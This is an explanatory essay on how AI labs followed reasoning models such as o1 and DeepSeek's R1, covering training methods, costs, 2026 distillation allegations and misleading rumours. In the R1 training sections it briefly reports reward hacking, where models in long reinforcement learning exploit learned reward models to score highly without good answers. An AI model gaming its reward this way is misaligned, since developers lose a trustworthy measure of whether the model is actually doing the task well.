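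Moonshot, the Chinese start-up behind the Kimi chatbot, released a mathematics model, k0-math, the same month. In Moonshot's internal tests, its AIME score was 83 per cent of that of o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, according to KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid but priorities are shifting says Moonshot AI founder*. Moonshot released a model for reasoning about images in December and a more general one, k1.5, in January 2025, according to Longport. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview in late November, and Google released an experimental version of Gemini called Flash Thinking on 19 December.

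The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved on a single attempt. MATH is an easier set of competition problems.

| Model | Developer | Date | AIME 2024 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 44.6 | 85.5 |
| o1, as first announced | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 74.4 | 94.8 |
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 52.5 | 91.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | Late November 2024 | 50.0 | 90.6 |
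| o1, December version | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 79.2 | 96.4 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 20 January 2025 | 77.5 | 96.2 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 79.8 | 97.3 |

DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 in competition mathematics and came close in several other areas. Its lead on the AIME was a fraction of one problem, and it trailed o1 on some other tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports that R1 scored 30 per cent on a test of obscure facts, compared with 47 for o1, and 71.5 per cent on graduate-level science questions, compared with 75.7. On the 2025 AIME, which nobody could have trained on, R1 solved 75 per cent of the problems and o1 solved 80. DeepSeek took most of o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble getting access to the model from mainland China.

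### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. To produce R1-Zero, its first reasoning model on this base, DeepSeek gave V3-Base problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. It instructed the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between labels, but didn't specify how to reason.

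The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. A simple program then rewarded correct answers, checking mathematical results against the known ones and running code on test cases. It also rewarded answers that used the labels properly. DeepSeek avoided the kind of learned reward model that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, because a model in long training tends to find answers that score highly but aren't good.

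The next step was an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group. If r is an answer's reward, its advantage A is

A = (r − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. Training adjusts the parameters to make the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If three of the four are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of only 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so a rare success counts for more than a routine one. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from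 the group.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. Let ρ be an answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and let A be its advantage. For a good answer, training maximises ρ × A, but counts ρ only up to 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, an answer with an advantage of 1.73 that has become 1.5 times as likely counts for 1.2 × 1.73, or 2.08, instead of 2.60, so making it even more likely would gain nothing. DeepSeek set a much looser limit for R1's first round of reinforcement learning, with ε at 10. It also used a small penalty to keep the model close to a reference copy, and replaced that copy every 400 steps.

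The older algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory. In DeepSeek's own test on a smaller model, the older algorithm did nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO therefore seems to have reduced the memory and tuning required, but a follower could probably have managed without it.

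DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each using 512 answers to 32 problems. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and taking the most common answer from many attempts raised it to 86.7 per cent. During training, its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

To fix R1-Zero's poor readability and mixed languages, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in four stages. It first trained the model to imitate a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, which human annotators and another DeepSeek model had rewritten in a more natural style. It then applied reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language. In the third stage, DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks,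 and trained V3-Base on all of them. A final round of reinforcement learning added learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only in the last 400 steps, because longer use led the model to exploit them.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers, rated by an AI judge) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| After imitating a few thousand solutions | 59.0 | 50.1 |
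| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| After imitating 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, after the last reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 87.6 |

The later stages added only two points in mathematics but turned R1-Zero into a usable product.

### What the $294,000 paid for

Guo and colleagues estimate that turning V3-Base into R1 cost $294,000, based on 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounted for $202,000, R1 for $82,000 and generating training examples for $10,000. The base model had cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, so the reasoning training added roughly 5 per cent.

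These are almost entirely execution costs. They leave out the trials that DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model before it scaled up. They also leave out salaries, annotators' pay, and the company's early attempts with two smaller models, which produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME.

The training runs were also short. R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 chips and R1 took about 80 more. Together they account for less than twelve days of the lag, which was more than four months. Some of the remaining time probably went on V3-Base, since DeepSeek released V3 only in late December. R1-Lite-Preview, released in November, was smaller and used a different base model, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. DeepSeek thus had a working approach before its best base model was ready.

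Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in all, and offers a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The tenfold difference is mostly between the base models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3-Base. Epoch's figure for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training was a small part of the total. V3-Base also accounts for most of R1's compute. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek would have had an efficient base model whether or not o1 existed, so the tenfold difference doesn't measure how much it saved by following OpenAI.

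### Whether DeepSeek needed o1

DeepSeek's researchers published GRPO in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. Other laboratories had the same general idea. Sequoia Capital introduced its podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* with the remark that combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind DeepMind's Go program had been "a holy grail for many leading AI labs". The press had also reported on such a project at OpenAI since late 2023, so some followers may have started before the September announcement.

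Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, wrote after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His comment is worth taking seriously because it credits a rival, although it also reminded readers that OpenAI had found them first. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* quotes Altman calling R1 "an impressive model", particularly for its price, and saying OpenAI would bring forward some releases.

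Moonshot's k1.5 fits the idea of multiple discovery too. It came out on the same day as R1, so neither company could have copied the other's paper, and it used a similarly simple design, with no tree search and no model to grade each step of the reasoning. But both companies had read OpenAI's announcement, which pointed towards large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and this could explain why their designs were similar.

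Guo and colleagues wanted a base model that could not have learned from o1's outputs, so they applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model from August 2024. It reached 22 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 8 per cent for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. Their wording could mean that they ran the experiment before o1's launch, which would be strong evidence of independent discovery. It could also mean only that the base model was older than o1, in which case they could have run the experiment after the launch.

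DeepSeek's early failures suggest that o1 did help. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. As their answers grew longer, both tended to repeat themselves without reasoning any better. It then moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters and saw large gains. The 32-billion model appears to have been Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released a week after OpenAI announced o1, so at least part of this second attempt came after the announcement. As in the search model, knowing that something similar had worked elsewhere would have been a good reason to continue after the first failures. But DeepSeek may have continued for other reasons, and it may have tried the 230-billion model before the announcement.

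Most likely, DeepSeek already had most of the parts, and o1 gave it a reason to combine them at full scale. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February and released its 230-billion-parameter model in May, but it showed no comparable reasoning model until ten weeks after o1. The timing suggests that o1 prompted the work, though DeepSeek could have been developing a reasoning model privately all along.

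Anthropic may have moved even faster. Epoch AI reports hearsay that the company reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, and finds it plausible. If it is true, Anthropic must have lacked little more than the decision to build one, or a hint about which method to use. It still didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025, so a working experiment was evidently far from a finished product.

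### Whether DeepSeek copied o1's reasoning

DeepSeek might also have relied on OpenAI's outputs. In January 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but Fortune noted that he gave no details. DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper, published that September, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3-Base had trained on web pages containing many answers written by those models.

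Those pages can't explain much of R1's reasoning if DeepSeek's dates are right. V3-Base's data ended in July 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1, so the answers in it came from older models. OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning, but that did not rule out distillation altogether, since some academics had trained models on long solutions they got by prompting o1.

Outside researchers mostly found DeepSeek's denial credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that it was as convincing as anything one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replication attempts suggested DeepSeek's method worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. Their success means that copying isn't needed to explain DeepSeek's results, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek didn't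 copy.

### What the published method added

After DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, followers no longer had to guess how to train a reasoning model. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported on 25 January that long chains of thought and self-reflection had emerged in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 8,000 problems. The team may have begun before R1 came out, since only five days had passed. The same week, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, released TinyZero, which applied R1-Zero's method to a number puzzle for about $30. Hugging Face started Open-R1, a public effort to rebuild the training code and data that DeepSeek had not released.

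None of these early projects matched R1, but they showed that people with very little money could now reproduce the effect on a small scale. Nearly all the followers of late 2024 had been companies with their own large models. Newcomers learned from DeepSeek's paper that rewarding correct final answers was enough, and that they could skip the more complicated approaches DeepSeek had tried and dropped. Sun thought R1 might have influenced almost all the research on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025.

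The method was less of an advantage to a company that was already close. DeepSeek applied its reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps and got 47 per cent on the 2024 AIME. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, which is the same size, had scored 50 per cent two months before DeepSeek published the method. At that size, Alibaba's engineers had done about as well with o1's demonstration, its clues and their own experience as DeepSeek did with its method.

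R1's outputs made a much bigger difference. DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model, without reinforcement learning, to imitate the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. The model then scored 72.6 per cent, compared with 63.6 for o1-mini. The examples come to about 4 billion tokens, whereas a base model is trained on trillions.

A team led by Stanford researchers took this further with s1, published at the end of January. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 problems, with reasoning written by Google's Flash Thinking, in 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics. The team did not need DeepSeek's recipe, because Google let users see its model's reasoning, while OpenAI had decided to hide its own model's.

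## Coding agents, where followers could also train on the leader's outputs

The s1 team needed to train on only 1,000 worked solutions from another company's model. Followers in coding could collect millions of such solutions, because the leader sold access to its model. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 too, but its followers had little reason to train on GPT-3's outputs because they could download better text from the web.

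A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs the tests, and uses the results to decide what to do next. The software that lets the model take these actions is called a harness. Anthropic released Claude Code, a harness for its Claude models, as a preview in February 2025 and for general use in May.

The start-up Cognition had already demonstrated an agent called Devin in March 2024. But in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) credit Anthropic with the first product that combined a good model and a good harness. They estimate that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue between May 2025 and August 2026. Some of that came from other uses of Claude, but rivals could still see that customers would pay a lot for an agent that finished real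 work.

Many experts date the change to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, because it was reliable enough to be left alone with longer tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, but they didn't find it better to use. A follower who aimed only at test scores could have missed what customers were paying for.

### From Codex to Kimi K3

OpenAI released a similar tool, Codex CLI, in April 2025, only about seven weeks after the Claude Code preview, so it had probably begun work before it saw Anthropic's product. Google released Gemini CLI in June and published its code, which Alibaba adapted for Qwen Code a month later. Followers could copy a basic harness with little effort, but they still needed a model that could use it well.

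In July 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2, Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder, and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released GLM-4.5, all open-weight models designed for agents or coding. DeepSeek followed with V3.1 in August. These models improved quickly. Kimi K2.6 outperformed Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's tests less than five months after Opus 4.5 was released.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests for which Moonshot gave results, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Most of the 35 tests covered vision and agents. scaling01 estimated that K3 was four to five and a half months behind the American leaders on Epoch AI's broader index.

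People who used K3 for programming also found it good but not equal to the best. Florian Brand, of the AI company Prime Intellect, found its code simpler and more readable than Codex's, but said that Codex caught problems K3 missed. He put K3 level with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, when OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6. Zhipu had released GLM 5.3 by August, and Alibaba had Qwen3.8-Max by October. Anthropic had meanwhile released the newer Fable 5.1.

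### The allegations of 2026

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms of service forbid such use. It said it had traced the campaigns through network addresses and account data, in some cases with help from other companies.

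According to Anthropic, Moonshot and MiniMax focused on coding and tool use, while DeepSeek focused on reasoning and also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) added more companies and much larger numbers.

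| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new count |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
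| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The periods differ too much for the table to show a rate of growth. Some of the exchanges also had purposes other than training. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek, besides saving exchanges for training, secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers.

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In July, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Fable 5 to develop K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic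 technology*).

Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have set a world record by researching, distilling, training and releasing K3 within 15 days of Fable's release. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes him dating Fable's release to 1 July, but scaling01 puts it in early June, 37 days before K3's. Even 37 days is very little time to train such a large model from scratch, though Moonshot could have added Fable's answers in the last stages of training. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that researchers who defended Moonshot pointed to the lack of evidence and to K3's own technical innovations. Anthropic's September report describes campaigns against its Opus models, so it supports the general charge against Moonshot better than the specific one about Fable.

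American officials and some outside experts disagree about how much distillation mattered. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation campaigns. The agencies called distillation the core of those companies' development strategy, according to Paganini (2026), in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*. Toner (2026), who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, saw strong evidence of distillation in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, but thought it unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese companies follow so quickly.

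Anthropic is in a good position to count exchanges with its own model, but it can't see how much those exchanges improved a competitor's model. It also competes with these companies and has an interest in the policy debate, since it supports export controls and argues that distillation makes Chinese progress look like evidence against those controls. In its September report, Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies had collected, but it gives no figures.

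### What a follower gets from the outputs

The clearest public measurements come from DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into Qwen models of several sizes. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on each benchmark, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters used for each token | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
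| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's ability on MATH, but scored only nine points above guessing on GPQA, where each question has four choices. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH. It guesses, with low confidence, that the saving across a broad set of abilities is several-fold, which would narrow but not remove a tenfold compute disadvantage.

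If each exchange came to about 10,000 tokens, the figure Epoch AI uses, some of the alleged campaigns would have produced far more than the 4 billion tokens DeepSeek used to distil R1 into Qwen. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would amount to 130 billion tokens, and Moonshot's first 3.4 million to 34 billion. DeepSeek's first 150,000 would come to only 1.5 billion.

Other experiments also suggest that the benefit depends on the student and the task. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning from three commercial models. On easy school mathematics, it scored 52 to 55 per cent, compared with 3 per cent after training on questions and answers alone. On the harder MATH problems, it scored only 12 to 16 per cent, compared with 11. DeepSeek's smallest student did far better on MATH with half as many parameters, probably because it started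 from a Qwen model that Alibaba had already trained heavily on mathematics.

Distillation can save search as well as execution. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites Alibaba's report that distillation brought a Qwen3 model to 74 per cent on the AIME in 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning uses its compute to search for strategies, and distillation skips that search. However, Alibaba was distilling its own model. The teacher model assessed the student's attempts token by token, which requires probabilities that companies don't normally sell with a model's answers.

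A follower that has only the leader's answers still needs to do its own reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that a leader's outputs give a model a useful start, but the large gains come when it practises on tasks whose results a program can check. The hard part is building many varied tasks that the model can't pass by cheating, and a follower can't copy those from the leader's answers. Zyphra trains on other companies' outputs, so the author has some incentive to play down how much those outputs help. But R1-Zero, which had no worked examples to imitate, supports the argument.

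In the July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand reach much the same view. Lambert thinks a follower can gain a few months in a particular field by training on a leader's outputs, but doubts that followers use the leaders' best models as judges throughout reinforcement learning. A large run involves tens of millions of attempts, so having such a model judge each one would be slow and extremely expensive. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges make that volume seem less impossible than it did in July, but an agent can use many exchanges on one task, and Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign mainly collected reasoning.

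Training on a leader's outputs also can't easily explain a follower that surpasses the leader. A White House memorandum from April 2026 said that models distilled without permission don't match the original's full performance. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replied that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1.

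### Separating the demonstration from the outputs

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has said there is no good analysis of how much distillation has contributed to these companies' progress. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urged policymakers to find out how much it contributes before they restrict access to models.

The cleanest test would be to train two copies of a model identically, except that only one learns from the leader's outputs, and put both through the same reinforcement learning. Brand doubts that any company will publish this comparison, because the company would have to reveal how it obtained the outputs.

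*TraceForge* (2026) comes close to measuring how much a leader's outputs help a follower at one stage of training. It trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on Fable 5's answers, with the reasoning rewritten in the style of Qwen models. On two coding tests, this model scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher than one trained on Fable 5's own reasoning. It scored 21 and 35 points higher than one trained on the reasoning and answers of Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in the Qwen family. Better answers from a leader therefore seem to help a small model a lot at this stage. The paper does not report whether the advantage would survive reinforcement learning. The researchers also offer a data service based on their method.

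Comparing real companies is harder, because few followers clearly lacked access to the leader's outputs. Thinking Machines used synthetic data from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was legal, but if Moonshot had trained K2.5 on Claude's answers, Claude could have indirectly influenced Inkling too. Microsoft tried to develop reasoning in a recent model without examples from other models. The Zyphra researcher doubts that Microsoft removed all such examples, because they are now all over the web.

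Google saw the same demonstrations and had abundant chips, but in July 2026 scaling01 found its models behind the best Chinese ones on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agents and short coding problems. If Google had used no rival's outputs, that gap would fit the view that training on a leader's outputs helps, but outsiders don't know what Google trained on. Google may also have had other priorities, as it seems to have had when GPT-3 appeared.

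Chinese followers also differ in ways other than their access to Claude. Some people in the industry told aiproem that other Chinese companies keep up by building on DeepSeek's open models (*The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*). According to Lambert, a Moonshot engineer said it helped that the company was trying to catch up rather than push the frontier, which is closer to an existence-proof explanation. This is one informal remark, and a company accused of copying would rather credit its choice of goal, but the remark fits the search model.

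Another comparison is possible when a leader announces a model without selling it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but let only selected partners use it, so followers knew what it could do but couldn't query it for outputs to train on. This lasted only about two months, because Anthropic then released Fable 5, which is almost as strong on Epoch AI's index.

Researchers could also study what happens when a leader makes its outputs harder to collect, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. If followers depend mainly on the leader's outputs, they should take longer to match these models than they took to match Opus 4.5. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts only a temporary setback for some companies, partly because China could develop its own industry for producing training data. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal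 AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios expects more lasting damage. Lambert and Brand believe that Chinese companies gained much more computing power over the same period, which would make the result hard to interpret.

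## Leaks and rumours that misled followers

A company that wants to match a coding agent can usually buy access to it and see what it does. Before a launch, followers often have only leaks and rumours, which are partial existence proofs. Sometimes the leader has built nothing, and a false report can set followers searching for a capability that doesn't exist. In other cases the capability is real, but the reports of its method or cost are wrong. A wrong method sends followers to the wrong approaches, and a wrong cost distorts their decision about whether to start.

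### From Q* to a theory of tree search

In November 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then agreed to reinstate him, Reuters reported that researchers at the company had written to the board about a powerful discovery. Reuters had not seen the letter. Some staff thought that a project called Q* might be a breakthrough, because it could solve certain maths problems at primary-school level. Altman soon called the story an "unfortunate leak", which more or less confirmed that the project existed.

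The story gave almost no information about the method, so outsiders began guessing from the name. In reinforcement learning, Q* is the usual symbol for the value of the best action, and A* is a well-known algorithm for searching through a tree of options. Other facts seemed to fit. Noam Brown, who had built poker programs that relied on search, had joined OpenAI that summer. In May 2023 the company had published a study of grading mathematical solutions one step at a time.

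The resulting theory had two parts. One was that OpenAI rewarded its model for each correct step. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a five-line solution that goes wrong in the fourth line. An outcome reward marks the whole solution as wrong, whereas step rewards mark the first three lines as right and the last two as wrong. Step rewards therefore give the model more information from each attempt, and don't give it credit for reaching the right answer by faulty reasoning.

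The other part was tree search, in which a program uses the model to generate several possible next steps, scores them, extends the best ones and goes back if a line of reasoning fails. Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go, estimates the value of a step by exploring what could follow it and passing the results back up the tree. The two parts fit together well because a search needs some way to score unfinished solutions.

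OpenAI's study was weaker support for this theory than it looked. Its researchers had used step grades to choose the best of many finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had published his own theory of Q* and extended it to o1 in September 2024. He guessed that o1 had learned from rewards for individual reasoning steps and that a checker helped it choose each step as it answered. In December he changed his mind in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. He now thought o1 wrote one long chain of thought and that large-scale reinforcement learning could explain its abilities. He still expected OpenAI to use other models to find errors partway through a solution.

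OpenAI's graph of accuracy rising with the compute used for each answer had been one clue that pointed towards search. It suggested that OpenAI could set the amount of compute, for instance by making a search wider. Lambert explained that a model that does no search could also produce this graph. OpenAI could have run the model many times on each problem, sorted the answers into groups by length and plotted each group's accuracy.

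A reader replied that OpenAI's own words had suggested o1 used no hidden search. The company had called o1 a model, not a system, and each chain of thought it published was a single sequence of text with no parallel branches. The reader had drawn the right conclusion from this in September, but Lambert's early articles had then made a hidden search seem very possible.

### Three attempts to explain or rebuild o1

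A team based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University started work as soon as OpenAI announced o1 and published its first report, *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024), within a month. The team studied the eight chains of thought that OpenAI had released. The longest, for a mathematics problem, ran to 18,751 tokens and contained "wait" 14 times. Two doctoral candidates in mathematics went through the reasoning to map its structure. The team noticed that o1 often went back after a mistake, and thought this resembled a tree search.

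The team therefore built trees of possible solution steps, using a model with 7 billion parameters to propose several options for each step. With three options per step and ten steps, the last level alone would have 59,049 nodes, so the team needed a reward model to discard bad steps early. The open reward model they tried did poorly on hard problems, so they replaced it with o1-mini. This meant they were using the leader's product to test a theory about how the leader had built it.

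A program then walked through each tree, including some of the wrong branches, and GPT-4o rewrote the result as continuous prose. This gave the team 327 examples of reasoning with mistakes and corrections. The table shows what percentage of 500 MATH problems two versions of the model each solved.

| Training | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 327 problems | 37.2 | 29.0 |
| Direct solutions to the 327 problems | 38.6 | 34.8 |
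| Solutions with mistakes and corrections | 47.0 | 42.8 |

Including the mistakes raised the score by about eight points, a useful gain for so little data. But o1-preview scored 85.5 on MATH, and Qin and colleagues had said from the start that they did not expect to match o1. They also said they lacked the evidence to confirm their theory of how o1's long reasoning worked. They had used trees to build the kind of text that DeepSeek's R1-Zero later learned to write without any examples.

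*O1-CODER* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), from Beijing Jiaotong University, took the comparison with Go further, calling o1 "clearly influenced by AlphaGo". It described a planned programming system that would combine Monte Carlo tree search, step rewards and reinforcement learning. The model would first outline a program in pseudocode, a mixture of ordinary language and code, then refine it step by step.

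In early tests by Zhang and colleagues, reasoning in pseudocode lowered the share of problems solved by three of the four Qwen models by between 5 and 10 percentage points, and raised it by half a point for the fourth. But when a model's reasoning took the right approach, pseudocode made the final code more likely to work. They expected further training to improve the pseudocode, but left the results of the full reinforcement learning for a later version.

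Zeng and colleagues, at Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote a plan for reproducing o1 but did not build the system. They thought search was crucial to o1 both in training and in answering. They argued that training needed search because o1's solutions were so long that sampling complete attempts might be too inefficient. They also guessed that OpenAI used step rewards for mathematics and programming. They concluded from OpenAI's published examples that o1 probably revised its reasoning in sequence when answering, because the text read that way and a tree search would take a lot of compute.

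| Part of the system | What Zeng and colleagues thought likely for o1 | What DeepSeek did for R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Finding good solutions in training | Tree search, or choosing the best of many attempts | 16 separate attempts at each problem |
| Rewards for mathematics and programming | A learned model that grades each step | A simple program that checks the final answer and format |
| Answering a question | One chain of reasoning that the model revises as it goes | One chain of reasoning that the model revises as it goes |

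They were right about the part they could see in the examples. DeepSeek succeeded with simpler methods on the two hidden parts. OpenAI has never published how it trained o1, so it may have used step rewards or tree search somewhere. Lambert still thought step rewards might have helped create early training examples. But Moonshot's k1.5 matched o1 in mathematics without either technique, so followers evidently did not need them for that.

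### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

DeepSeek tried both parts of the theory before settling on its final method, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes these failures. It gives three reasons for dropping step rewards. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step. It is also hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps by hand. Finally, a model in training learns to exploit a learned reward model, and retraining the reward model takes more compute and complicates the process.

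DeepSeek found that grading each step of a model's reasoning was good for ranking several finished answers or guiding a search, which is close to how OpenAI had used step grades in 2023. But in large-scale reinforcement learning, the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation.

DeepSeek tried tree search by having its model split answers into parts and using a second model, called a value model, to estimate which unfinished answers were promising. It planned to train both models on the solutions the search found, search again with the improved models, and repeat. AlphaGo had improved this way, but language has far more possible continuations than a board game. DeepSeek therefore limited how far the search could extend from each point, and the model then tended to get stuck on solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. The value model was also hard to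 train, and because it guided every step, its errors made all the later steps worse.

DeepSeek added that its failures did not rule out using these approaches to build good reasoning models. One team may fail because of its choice of model, scoring or settings, as in the search model when a test of the right approach fails. Researchers have kept working on tree search. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds it into reinforcement learning and cuts the model's text into pieces of 256 tokens, so nobody has to define a step. A solution can be up to 16,384 tokens long, or about 64 pieces. In tests of pieces from 128 to 1,024 tokens, 256 gave the best balance between exploring many paths and limiting computation.

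We can't blame the Q* rumour for DeepSeek's detour into tree search. DeepSeek says it took the idea from AlphaGo and its successor, AlphaZero, which any AI researcher would have known about. The rumour may have made tree search more attractive, but it was already an obvious idea to try. DeepSeek also moved on to something else when its attempts failed, which is the response that wastes the least effort on a wrong clue.

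### Reflection 70B

The clearest recent case of a false existence proof came a week before the release of o1. On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the American start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the best open-weight model in the world. He said he had trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to notice and correct its own mistakes. His published scores put it ahead of much larger models on several tests, with 99.2 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems.

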